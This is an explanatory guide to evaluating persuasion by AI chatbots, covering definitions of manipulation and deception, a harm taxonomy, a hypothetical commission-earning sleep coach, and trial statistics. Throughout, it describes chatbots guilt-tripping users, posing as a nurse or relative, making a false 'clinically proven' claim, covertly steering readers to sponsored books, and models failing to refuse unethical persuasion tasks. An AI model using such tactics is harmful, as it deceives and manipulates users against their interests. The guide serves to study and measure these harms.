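# How to Evaluate AI Persuasion and Its Harms in Selling, Behaviour Change and Deception

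## What persuasion, manipulation and deception mean, and how each can harm

AI persuasion is the influence that artificial intelligence systems have on what people believe and do. Most current concern is about chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to write fluent replies to users. Some of these products are meant to persuade. Firms sell writing assistants with a persuasive setting, and people sign up for chatbot coaching in weight loss or study skills because they want to be pushed. Other chatbots persuade as a by-product of answering questions. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, see a new kind of risk because a chatbot can adjust to the user's replies during a conversation, can work in small steps over a long period, and writes far more than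 any human could review.

Researchers can measure how much such a system influences people, but whether it should influence them, and by these means, depends on distinctions that philosophers have drawn mostly since the late 1970s and still argue about.

### Forms of influence

For an evaluation, a suitable definition of persuasion is any influence, short of force, aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Some writers also include threats, while others include only reasoned argument. El-Sayed and colleagues count both argument and manipulation as persuasion but exclude coercion.

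Suppose a health service offers a chatbot to help people stop smoking, and a user writes that he will put off his quit date until after the summer. The chatbot could reply with figures on what another few months of smoking does to his heart and lungs, and a link to the evidence. That is rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine and reject. The chatbot could instead write that his children would be ashamed to read this conversation. That is manipulation, which persuades by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. If the chatbot claimed to have smoked for twenty years and lost a brother to lung cancer, that would be deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, whether by lies, omission or a false identity.

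*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes coercion as constraining someone's options until the only rational course left is the one the coercer wants. A chatbot would come close to this if it threatened to send the transcript to the man's employer unless he named a quit date tonight. Nudging leaves every option in place but changes how the choice is presented. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, had in mind things like the order of dishes in a cafeteria. A chatbot might nudge the man by giving him a form with next Monday already filled in as the quit date.

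These forms can occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. Manipulation can also look like rational persuasion, as when, on their account, someone gives reasons in technical language that the listener cannot follow. An evaluator therefore has to classify each move in a reply before judging a whole conversation or product.

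Both groups of authors treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who wants the house clean and falsely tells a partner that a mother is coming to visit. The partner reasons soundly, but from a false premise. Deception therefore needs a separate check of whether the statements are true and whether they leave out anything material. The smoker's shame at the thought of his children, by contrast, doesn't require a false belief.

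Whether nudges are manipulative is still disputed. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent fatality rate, and a surgeon has to put it one way or the other. Some defenders of nudging infer that choosing the frame on purpose is not manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) includes a reply: passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Susser and colleagues judge a nudge by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness in decision-making or corrects one. By that test, the smoker's form is fairly innocent if the date is plain to see and easy to change, but less so if the chatbot makes the other dates hard to find.

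### Influence without intention

"Aimed" and "deliberately" are hard words to apply to software. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, avoid this problem by defining AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users, whether or not anyone intends it. One of their cases is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who talked with the company's language model LaMDA and decided in 2022 that it was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him of this.

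The difficulty is greater with manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries out many versions of a platform's screens and notifications and keeps whichever produce more purchases or votes. The algorithm may well end up using tricks that anyone would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them, even though nobody did. One can respond that only beings with intentions can manipulate, that manipulation doesn't require intention, or that the fault lies with a designer who took too little care over what the system might do.

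El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by the system's output. This suits testing better, because an evaluator can apply the definition to a transcript without first settling what, if anything, the system intended. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce what users believe, prefer or do by misrepresenting information or exploiting mental shortcuts and cognitive biases (predictable errors of judgement), in a way likely to degrade the quality or independence of users' decisions.

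Deception is more closely tied to purpose. A chatbot deceives a patient when it poses as a nurse on its operator's instructions, but it only misleads him when it misstates a dose by mistake. A system that was rewarded for sales in training, and came to make false claims because they increase sales, is harder to classify. Nobody chose the false claims, but they serve a goal. El-Sayed and colleagues use a definition from Park and colleagues that covers this case, under which a system deceives when it regularly leads people to believe false things while pursuing a goal other than truth.

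### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers agree more on examples of manipulation than on its definition. Openly appealing to guilt is a good test case because it is a standard example, yet several proposed definitions don't fit it. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* uses a version by the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York City, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. Over a whole weekend, he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. He hides nothing, knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and thinks she ought to feel that way. She cancels the trip. A chatbot that kept reminding a user how hurt her parents would be if she moved abroad would be doing the same thing.

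One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. That would describe subliminal advertising if it worked as people imagine. But Janice deliberates, weighing the trip against her parents' fear, so on a strict reading her father has not manipulated her. On a looser reading, every non-rational influence counts. That includes Mike's case, but also graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body and dressing up for a job interview, which few people would call manipulation.

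Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. Guilt out of proportion to any wrong is a faulty emotion, so the account can cover Janice's case however open her father is. Noggle's early version judges faults by the influencer's own standards, and *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) takes its title from this feature. Mike thinks the guilt is appropriate, so on that version he manipulates nobody. Other philosophers use an objective standard, by which he does manipulate if the guilt really is excessive. The objective version is easier to apply to chatbots, because it is hard to establish what a language model regards as appropriate guilt. Nagging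 and peer pressure remain a problem for both versions, because they can wear a person down without making her beliefs false or her emotions disproportionate.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence: intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The definition explains well why people feel played only once they find out. A guilt trip can be obvious to its target, but Susser and colleagues answer that the manipulator has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. They hold that, strictly speaking, manipulation succeeds only while the target is unaware of it, because people who notice an influence can take it into account.

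Klenk rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, and his counterexamples are hard to answer. Janice can see exactly what her father is doing, and it works anyway. A woman who works in online marketing recognises the advertisements for baby products that she keeps seeing as her thirtieth birthday approaches, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Klenk also objects that, on that view, influence would stop being manipulation if the target happened to notice it, even though the manipulator had done nothing different. If hiddenness is what makes influence manipulative, a notice that tells users what a chatbot is trying to do removes the fault, but if Klenk is right, it may not.

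Klenk proposes that a manipulator wants some behaviour and picks a method of getting it, disregarding whether the method shows the target any reasons for behaving that way. He first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he later prefers "indifference", because the older word suggested lazy people and the typical manipulator is a schemer. The description fits a system rewarded in training only for sales or minutes of use, since the reward does not depend on giving the user reasons. The account is also very broad, and it counts parents as manipulators when they get small children to do things without explaining why. Klenk accepts this result and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible.

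Several philosophers place manipulation between argument and force, where some kinds of pressure fall. For example, a doctor might let a patient see that she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to explain both trickery and pressure as ways of getting people to make mistakes. Under pressure, the mistake is to act against one's own better judgement, as Janice does if she cancels a trip that she still thinks she should take. Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, gave up on a strict definition and argued that influences only resemble the clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees.

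The dispute over how to define manipulation matters less for evaluation. Barnhill has argued that in much of applied ethics people need not agree on a definition; they can identify the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. Two readers can both find an appeal to guilt or a false deadline in the same transcript. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens the capacity to reason covers open tactics as well as hidden ones. For a tester, it is safer to include too much than too little, even if the law draws the line more narrowly.

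### Process harm and outcome harm

Process harm comes from the way someone tries to persuade a person, and it can occur even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm comes from the resulting change in what the person believes or does. El-Sayed and colleagues find process harm only in manipulation, but they find that both rational persuasion and manipulation can lead to outcome harm.

Rational persuasion can cause harm when people don't know all the relevant facts. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal, but has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Advice that is sound for most people can also be wrong for the person who receives it. In another of their examples, counting calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but harm another who is already underweight.

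Manipulation sometimes does good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. It is plausible both that the friend does no wrong on balance and that honest help would have been better. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a real moral reason against it, which other considerations can outweigh. A chatbot that shames a smoker into quitting may add years to the smoker's life, but the shaming is still *pro tanto* wrong.

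The source of that harm is less settled. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. It also argues that manipulation replaces people's choices about their own lives with those of outsiders who probably know less about them. This second reason links process to outcome, since people steered by others are more likely to end up with something that does not suit them. El-Sayed and colleagues make a similar argument for focusing on process, and add that outcomes have many causes and that people agree more readily about bad means than about bad results.

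Some disagree. Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is wrong only where it infringes some other right. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a victim of manipulation can remain fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. So an evaluator who reports process harm does better to name the tactic and explain how it interferes with the user's reasoning than to infer a loss of autonomy from the word "manipulative".

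El-Sayed and colleagues sort the harms of AI persuasion into eight kinds, with examples that are mostly hypothetical.

| Kind of harm | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Loss of access to money or resources, or of the ability to build wealth and take part in financial decisions | A mental health chatbot persuades a user to avoid public places so as to have fewer anxiety attacks; the user eventually quits work and runs short of money |
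| Physical | Injury to a person's body or life | A user follows a chatbot's incorrect treatment plan and forgoes effective care |
| Environmental | Damage to living organisms, and practices that add to pollution or climate change | A system talks farmers into using an unsafe pesticide |
| Psychological | Damage to mental and emotional well-being | A chatbot keeps confirming a user's belief that nobody understands him, and he does not seek professional help |
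| Sociocultural | Damage to social cohesion, or to individuals as members of a group | Long use of an AI companion leads to radicalisation and isolation |
| Political | Damage to individual political decisions or to political debate and institutions | A voting-advice chatbot talks a user into backing a candidate who campaigned against one of the user's core values |
| Privacy | Violation of a legal or moral right to privacy | A chatbot persuades a user to hand over passwords or somebody else's personal details |
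| Autonomy | Loss of the ability to make one's own choices, informed by reasons and facts | A user comes to rely on a system for decisions about jobs and partners, and loses the skill and the will to make them |

The first example began as advice about anxiety and ended in the loss of an income, but an evaluator who checked only the user's symptoms would have recorded a success. Autonomy appears on both sides of the division because a manipulative reply violates it in the moment and a user may lose it through months of dependence. The map does not include estimates of how common these harms are, and which of them deserve most attention depends on whether the system is selling, trying to shape behaviour or opinion, or relying on a false belief.

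Propensity is how often a system uses a given persuasive or manipulative behaviour, which matters for process harm even if nobody is influenced. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change compared with a baseline, such as no message or a static text, and outcome harm requires such a change.

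## Deciding which context a case belongs to

An evaluator has to decide which context a case belongs to before measuring anything, because the same effect can be welcome in one context and alarming in another. For example, doubling the number of people who follow a chatbot's advice is good if the chatbot is advising patients to take their blood-pressure tablets, but harmful if it is telling bank customers to move their savings into a "safe account" that belongs to a thief.

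The setting also affects which tactics an evaluator is likely to find. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) includes a sentence-by-sentence count of persuasion strategies in three scenarios. Appeals to scarcity made up 15 per cent of the sentences in a hotel scenario and 6.4 per cent in one called MakeMePay, but appeared in only two of the 5,078 sentences in the donation scenario. ChatGPT-4o labelled the sentences, with about 88 per cent accuracy in a small human check, so the shares are approximate. Even so, an evaluator who tested a model only on charity appeals could easily miss its use of scarcity.

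### The three contexts

Commercial persuasion aims at a sale, a subscription or continued paid use, as when a shopping assistant recommends boots or a companion app pleads with a user not to cancel. Behavioural persuasion aims to shape conduct or opinion in health, politics or education, as when a tutoring chatbot talks a pupil into trying a problem again before seeing the answer. Whatever its aim, persuasion is deceptive if it depends on the person holding a false belief. For example, a chatbot might pose as a grandson in trouble and ask for money.

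| | Commercial | Behavioural | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The seller, and anyone who earns money from the recommendation; the buyer too, if the product suits | The patient or pupil; in politics, often a campaign or cause | The deceiver, and only occasionally the person deceived |
| What the person expects of the speaker | A salesperson's bias if the sale is obvious, neutral advice if it is not | A coach or teacher on their side; in politics, an open advocate or a neutral guide | Honesty about the facts and about who is speaking |
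| What counts as success | A purchase that the buyer still wants after learning who paid for the recommendation | Better health, lasting knowledge, or an opinion that rests on accurate facts | For the deceiver, an act that the person would have refused if they had known the truth; for the evaluator, a system that will not take part |
| Natural baseline | A search page or shop listing for the same products | A leaflet, an ordinary lesson or a static text with the same content | An honest version of the same message, or a human fraudster |
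| Typical harm | Money spent on something unsuitable or overpriced | Advice that is wrong for this person, dependence on the system, a vote against one's own values | Stolen money or data, or a dangerous decision based on a false belief |

The natural baseline for judging a chatbot's persuasion is whatever people would otherwise have used. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular eBook readers chose a book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, hardly more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. With a chatbot instructed to push those titles, 61.2 per cent did. The search page is a fair comparison because online shops already sell places on such pages. For a chatbot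 that encourages vaccination, the leaflet that a clinic would otherwise hand out would make more sense.

### Where the division fails

Selling and behaviour change are purposes, while deception is a method, so a case can belong to more than one context. A booking assistant that says "one room left" when twelve are free is both selling and deceiving. A vaccination chatbot that falsely claims to have worked as a nurse is deceiving people to improve their health. If the evaluator can choose only one label, the record will omit either the purpose or the deception.

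An evaluator needs to consider both the method and the purpose of a case. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which is about AI agents influencing other agents, separates persuasion, deception and coercion by how each changes the target's decision. Dividing cases by method alone like this is tidier, but it doesn't tell an evaluator whether to compare a deceptive message with a shop listing or with a leaflet. If purpose were the only criterion, an honest salesman and a swindler would be in the same class.

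Deception and guilt-tripping are both methods, but only deception has a context of its own. The best reason for this is that deception changes what the measurements mean. When an honest and accurate health message has a larger effect, more people usually benefit, but when the message works through a false belief, a larger effect means that more people have acted on something untrue. A guilt trip doesn't have to involve a false belief, since it can work on someone who has all the facts.

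In practice, deception works best as a second label. The evaluator first records the purpose, then adds "deceptive" if the message persuades through a false belief. The evaluator uses "deceptive" alone only in cases like the fake grandson, where the message offers no real product or advice.

Some cases also don't fit neatly into any of the three contexts. Charities use chatbots to ask for donations, and researchers have trained language models to persuade people to repay overdue debts. Neither is clearly selling, because a donor buys nothing and a debtor already owes the money. A donation appeal probably fits best with behavioural persuasion because the charity wants people to act differently, but the evaluator should say that this was a judgement call.

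### Other ways of dividing the cases

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, sort cases by the topic of the wrongdoing. Their test framework, PersuSafety, gives language models 472 unethical persuasion tasks on six topics: personal relationships, marketing, careers, finance, digital privacy and security, and health. Each task has a level of harm, from temporary discomfort to severe threats to safety, mental health or basic rights. The framework lists 15 tactics separately, including false scarcity, guilt-tripping and pretended expertise.

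Separating topic from tactic avoids the overlap in the threefold division. It also allows for similar tactics appearing under different topics. For example, Liu and colleagues mention artificial deadlines when describing marketing and artificial urgency when describing finance. Their tasks are well suited to testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, which most of the eight models they tested did not do consistently. The tasks are less useful for evaluating a product with a good purpose. The six topics do not include politics or education. Liu and colleagues add 100 ethically neutral tasks, but they leave out good causes such as charity because the simulated listener agrees too easily.

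*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) groups experiments into five fields: public health, politics, e-commerce and marketing, misinformation, and charity. An evaluator can use these to find comparable studies. But the list has the same flaw as the threefold division, because it defines misinformation by truth and the other groups by purpose. The survey puts propaganda articles written by GPT-3 under politics, but AI-written disinformation for social media under misinformation. It also puts that disinformation in the same group as chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories.

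A third approach is to pick domains where a bad decision can do serious harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, chose public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while others turned over cards with one-sided information. The cards imitated what people might otherwise read about each domain: opinions presented as summaries of top search results, the "bulls say" and "bears say" arguments of an investment site, or reviews by a fictional focus group. This matching of baseline to domain is worth copying. The results also differed by domain. Compared with the cards, the chatbot made people significantly more willing to stake bonus money on their investment strategy, but not significantly more willing to give up bonus money for a trial of a supplement.

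The supplement trial also shows that classifying a case by its domain, here "health", can leave out who profits. Participants compared two invented products for sleep, digestion or inflammation, and could then give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply from an online retailer. They were making a purchase as well as a decision about their health.

### Questions for placing a case

Five questions, taken in order, will place most cases.

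1. Whose goal does the persuasion serve? The answer fixes the purpose and usually the baseline. An evaluator can look at who pays whom, what the operator has told the system to do, and what its training rewarded. There may be several goals. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, a statement by an AI company about the dangers of funding its chatbot through advertising, has the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would explore causes such as stress, surroundings and habits. One with advertisers would also have a reason to look for a sale, and the two aims often coincide but not always. Outsiders may struggle to find out, because, as Salvi and colleagues point out, it is hard to audit such a system without access to its objectives, constraints and logs.

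2. Does the person know whose goal it is? Of the readers whom the chatbot actively steered towards sponsored books, 22.3 per cent reported noticing any bias, and only 14.6 per cent did when the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent. A notice in the terms of use therefore doesn't settle the question. People's assumptions also vary. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that one user may take a reply as expert advice while another takes the same reply as a company script. They want researchers to find out what users think of the system before and during the conversation, which would include asking whose interests they believe it serves.

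3. Is the belief that the person relies on true? The evaluator needs to find the belief without which the person would not have acted, whether it concerns the product, the risk or the speaker, and check it against the evidence. *Inter-Agent Influence* treats the ability to identify what the target cannot verify as one of the skills that deception requires, so claims that users have no means of checking deserve the closest look. One false statement may be a mistake, but a pattern of them that serves the system's goal is a reason to add the "deceptive" label.

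4. Can the person undo the act? Someone can return a pair of boots but cannot take back a vote, and a bank may not recover a transfer. A right to change one's mind also helps only those who learn the truth. Salvi and colleagues let people choose between their book and a dollar in cash, then revealed the sponsorship and let them choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points where the chatbot had actively promoted titles, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.2 points for the search page. Most people who had kept their book still kept it, but some clearly wanted a second chance.

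5. Is the person vulnerable to this message? El-Sayed and colleagues list youth, some mental health conditions, loneliness, poverty and lack of knowledge about the subject. Timing matters as well, so a person may be vulnerable at one hour and not at another. The weakness has to bear on the message: a rich investor who knows a great deal about shares may know nothing about medicine. El-Sayed and colleagues also single out companion chatbots as a setting in which people are easier to manipulate.

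The evaluator uses the answers about purpose, knowledge and truth to decide which context a case belongs to. The reversibility of the act and the vulnerability of the person do not change the context, but they affect how much damage an error can do and therefore how much evidence the evaluator should demand. An undisclosed commission is a commercial case whether the product is a novel or a drug, but the drug calls for a much stricter test.

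### A sleep coach that earns commission

A hypothetical company offers a free chatbot to adults who sleep badly. The chatbot can link to a herbal supplement that costs £30 a bottle, and the company earns £6 whenever a user buys one through the link. The company discloses the commission in the terms of use but not in the chat. Nobody has run a clinical trial of the supplement, and the seller takes back only unopened bottles. The chatbot has the three conversations below with the same user, Omar, within a fortnight.

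In the first, Omar writes that he goes to bed at eleven and lies awake until one. The coach suggests going to bed at half past twelve for a week and getting up at seven every day, and explains that a regular rising time helps the body settle into a rhythm. The company earns nothing if he follows the advice, Omar rightly thinks it is for his benefit, and he can drop the plan after one night. This is behavioural persuasion, and the natural baseline is a leaflet with the same advice. The evaluator should still ask whether Omar drives for a living, since a shorter night could leave him drowsy at the wheel.

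A week later Omar is a little better but still impatient. The coach says that some users like the supplement, admits that the evidence is thin, and gives him the link. The main goal is now a sale, so the conversation is commercial even though its subject is health. The baseline for the purchase is a shop listing for sleep products, but the evaluator also has to check whether Omar sleeps any better. He may well assume that the coach is impartial about the supplement because its free advice worked. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that trust can make people more open to good arguments but can also help someone manipulate them. Everything the coach says is true, so whether it is deceptive depends on its failure to mention the commission. The omission counts as deception if the company intends it to make users think the recommendation is impartial and Omar buys for that reason. To find out, the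 evaluator would have to look at the company's instructions and ask users what they believed.

A rule based on topic might not catch this. When OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT, it planned to label them, separate them from the answers and keep them away from topics such as health, mental health and politics. OpenAI's help page includes the same topic restriction. Such a rule should keep a supplement advertisement out of a conversation about insomnia, but the coach's recommendation is part of the answer itself.

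In the third conversation, Omar says he doesn't want to waste £30. The coach replies that the supplement is "clinically proven" to help people fall asleep twenty minutes faster, and Omar buys it. The trial behind this claim never took place, so he has relied on a false belief. The purpose is still commercial, but the case is also deceptive if the claim was more than a stray error. To find out, the evaluator would search other transcripts for the claim, especially those in which users hesitated over the price. Omar loses his money once he opens the bottle, and he may put off seeing a doctor while he waits for the supplement to work. He is also vulnerable, because he is short of sleep and can't easily check whether the trial happened.

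## Measuring how far a system moves people

Omar bought the supplement after talking to the sleep-coaching chatbot, but he might have bought it anyway. The company can't tell from its sales records, which don't show what customers would have done without the chatbot. To estimate the chatbot's effect, an evaluator needs to compare its users with a group of similar people who never talked to it.

### Random assignment

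Comparing people who chose to use a chatbot with people who did not is quick but unreliable. Someone who opens a sleep coach at two in the morning is probably more desperate than someone who glances at a product page, and readier to spend £30. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which some patients at a large Chinese hospital were offered a chatbot to consult before seeing the doctor. Only 17 per cent of them used it, and younger, male, employed and first-time patients were more likely to. Comparing users with non-users would have mixed up the effect of the chatbot with the effects of age and work. The researchers therefore chose at random who received the offer, and compared everyone who received it with everyone who did not.

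Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Comparing a single group before and after is a poor substitute because, for example, people tend to look for help with sleep when they are sleeping worst, so many of them will sleep better a month later whatever they do.

The groups can still affect each other. A doctor who kept seeing patients prepared by the chatbot might have started prescribing less to everyone, which would have shrunk the measured difference. To check for this, the hospital researchers first chose at random which doctors would see any patients with chatbot access, then gave access to half of those doctors' patients. Patients without access received similar treatment whether or not their doctor also saw patients with access, so there was no sign of spillover.

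An evaluator also has less control over a chatbot than over a leaflet. Wardle and colleagues note that each reply depends on what the user has written, so every participant has a different conversation. A trial measures the average effect of one model, with one set of instructions, over the conversations that happened to take place. Technical faults affect that average too. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a trial of a fact-checking chatbot in three countries, one participant complained of waiting two minutes for replies, and a faster system might have had a larger immediate effect.

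### The baseline

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* used two baselines. The 25,982 American adults in the study either read a short political message by a language model, read one by human researchers, or gave their opinion without reading anything. Comparing the first group with the group that read nothing measures the effect of the model's messages, and comparing it with the second group shows whether those messages persuade more than human ones.

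How persuasive a chatbot appears depends on what it is compared with. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested arguments for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that American states charge their own residents. On a five-point scale of support, a chatbot moved people 0.363 points further than a video on an unrelated topic did. It moved them only 0.014 points further than a video of a teacher arguing for the policy, a difference well within chance. The researchers had picked the teacher's video because it had a large effect in earlier research, and a less persuasive one would have made the chatbot look better. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* compared a model's messages with ones written by laypeople, so the similar effects it found don't show that a model can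 match a professional campaigner.

If the control group does nothing, the effects of novelty or of a few minutes of attention may be mistaken for persuasion by the chatbot. To avoid this, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had their control group chat with an AI about neutral topics such as recycling. Salvi and colleagues separated the effect of the chat format from that of the sales pitch by comparing their book-selling chatbot with a chat that placed the sponsored titles without promoting them, as well as with the search page. The chatbot's lead over that chat was 34.4 percentage points, only 4.4 fewer than its lead over the search page, so most of the effect came from the promotion rather than the switch from search to chat.

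For the sleep coach, the neutral page should give the price, the ingredients and the state of the evidence. If the page left out the evidence and the coach mentioned it, the trial would compare different facts as well as different ways of selling.

### The outcome

Asking people how persuasive they found a message is the cheapest way to measure persuasion, but also one of the worst. In the immigration study, Chen and colleagues note that such ratings rarely correlate with actual changes of opinion, and criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on them when it assessed the risk from its o1 model.

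Asking people about their own beliefs before and after is better, although some will give the answer they think the researcher wants. A stated intention to buy is closer to an actual purchase, but people can state one without spending anything, so it will usually overstate sales. To make people choose with real money, the evaluator could give each participant £30 to keep or spend on the supplement, though people may spend a windfall more freely than their wages. Later behaviour, such as purchases with their own money, is the most relevant outcome for many harms. It is slow to collect, and it misses people who have changed their minds but have not yet had a chance to act.

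The choice of outcome can change which system looks most persuasive. In two experiments with 17,950 responses, Hackenburg and colleagues had language models ask British adults to sign real petitions. They counted people as signing only if they entered their name and email address and completed every step. Compared with neutral conversations, persuasive ones raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18). Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but came last for signing, at 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies came first, at 23.7.

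These correlations are imprecise. With 15 conditions, a rough 95 per cent interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the two effects could still be moderately related. But in the experiments, opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did, which is a good reason to expect the two outcomes to differ. An evaluator who only asked about opinions could miss a chatbot that is very good at getting people to act on what they already believe.

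People's reports of their own behaviour are weaker evidence than records of it. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* relies on self-reports for every outcome, including whether people would share misinformation, and acknowledges as a limitation that nobody observed actual sharing. The hospital trial used medical records to measure prescriptions and tests.

### Follow-up, sample and dropout

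An effect measured minutes after a conversation is probably at its peak. A later survey can show how much of it remains, but only among the people who respond. In the immigration study, 5,198 people took part and 3,412 returned five weeks later. If the third who did not return were those the chatbot had irritated, the follow-up would make the effect look more durable than it was. Evaluators should check whether similar numbers and kinds of people dropped out of each group.

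Dropout during the trial itself can distort the result more. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 1,000 people who sleep badly to the neutral page and 1,000 to the coach. The supplement is bought by 220 people in the first group and 300 in the second. But 100 people in the coach's group close the chat after two messages and buy nothing. If the evaluator leaves them out as "incomplete", the coach's rate rises from 30 per cent to 33.3 per cent (300 out of 900), and the effect grows from 8 percentage points to 11.3 because the evaluator has removed the people the coach impressed least. The evaluator can avoid this error by analysing everyone in their originally assigned group, which statisticians call analysis by intention to treat.

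An evaluator can still look up whether participants who dropped out made a purchase, but their answers to opinion questions are missing. The best remaining check is to assume the worst about those answers. In the first petition experiment, 4.0 per cent of participants left after assignment. If both groups lost that share, and everyone who left the persuasive chats would have refused to sign while everyone who left the neutral chats would have signed, the effect would fall from 12.8 percentage points to about 8. The finding therefore survives this check, but it would not if 30 per cent had dropped out.

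Most participants in these studies belong to online panels and are paid to pay attention, which probably inflates the effects. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found panel members more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people recruited through social media advertisements. The choice of topics can also inflate the effects. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used issues on which an earlier study had found fairly strong persuasion. That was sensible for testing whether a disclosure weakens persuasion, but it would be misleading for estimating how persuasive chatbots usually are.

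### Differences and ratios

With everybody counted, 22 per cent of the sleep coach's control group bought the supplement and 30 per cent of those who talked to the coach did. The difference is 8 percentage points, or one extra sale for every 12 or 13 conversations. To allow for chance, the evaluator first computes a standard error from the two rates and the group sizes:

√(0.22 × 0.78 / 1,000 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0195, or 1.95 points

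The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 8-point difference, from about 4.2 to 11.8 points. If the evaluator repeated the trial many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals computed this way would contain the true difference. With only 100 people in each group, the interval would run from −4.1 to 20.1 points, and the same 8-point difference could easily be due to chance. The interval does not account for a bad baseline or for people who dropped out.

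The risk ratio divides one rate by the other. Here it is 30 / 22, or 1.36, so people who talked to the coach were 36 per cent more likely to buy. The odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, where odds are buyers divided by non-buyers. The odds are 300 / 700 after the chat and 220 / 780 after the page, so the odds ratio is 1.52. Researchers often report odds ratios because logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them.

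The same 8-point difference can go with very different ratios:

| Buy after the page | Buy after the chat | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5.00 | 5.44 |
| 22% | 30% | 8 points | 1.36 | 1.52 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 points | 1.09 | 5.44 |

The difference misleads when evaluators apply it to a setting with a different starting rate. If 95 per cent of people already buy, a rise of 8 points is impossible, and if 1 per cent do, it would multiply sales by nine. The risk ratio misleads when the outcome is rare, because a rise from one buyer in 10,000 to two is a doubling even though it adds only one buyer. The ratio also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. The coach raises the share who buy by 36 per cent but lowers the share who don't by only 10 per cent.

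Odds ratios mislead people who read them as risk ratios. A press release might report an odds ratio of 1.52 as "52 per cent more likely to buy", and the last row of the table shows how much larger this error becomes when most people buy anyway. If the evaluator publishes both percentages and the group sizes, readers can calculate all three measures.

### Opinion scales

A one-point difference on a seven-point scale is hard to interpret on its own, and another study may have used a scale from 0 to 100. The standardised mean difference makes such results comparable by dividing the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Suppose people rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they believe the supplement would help them sleep. The average is 3.6 after the page and 4.0 after the chat with the coach, with a standard deviation of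 1.6 in both groups. The standardised difference is 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 60 per cent of the coach's group rate the supplement above the page group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the coach had no effect.

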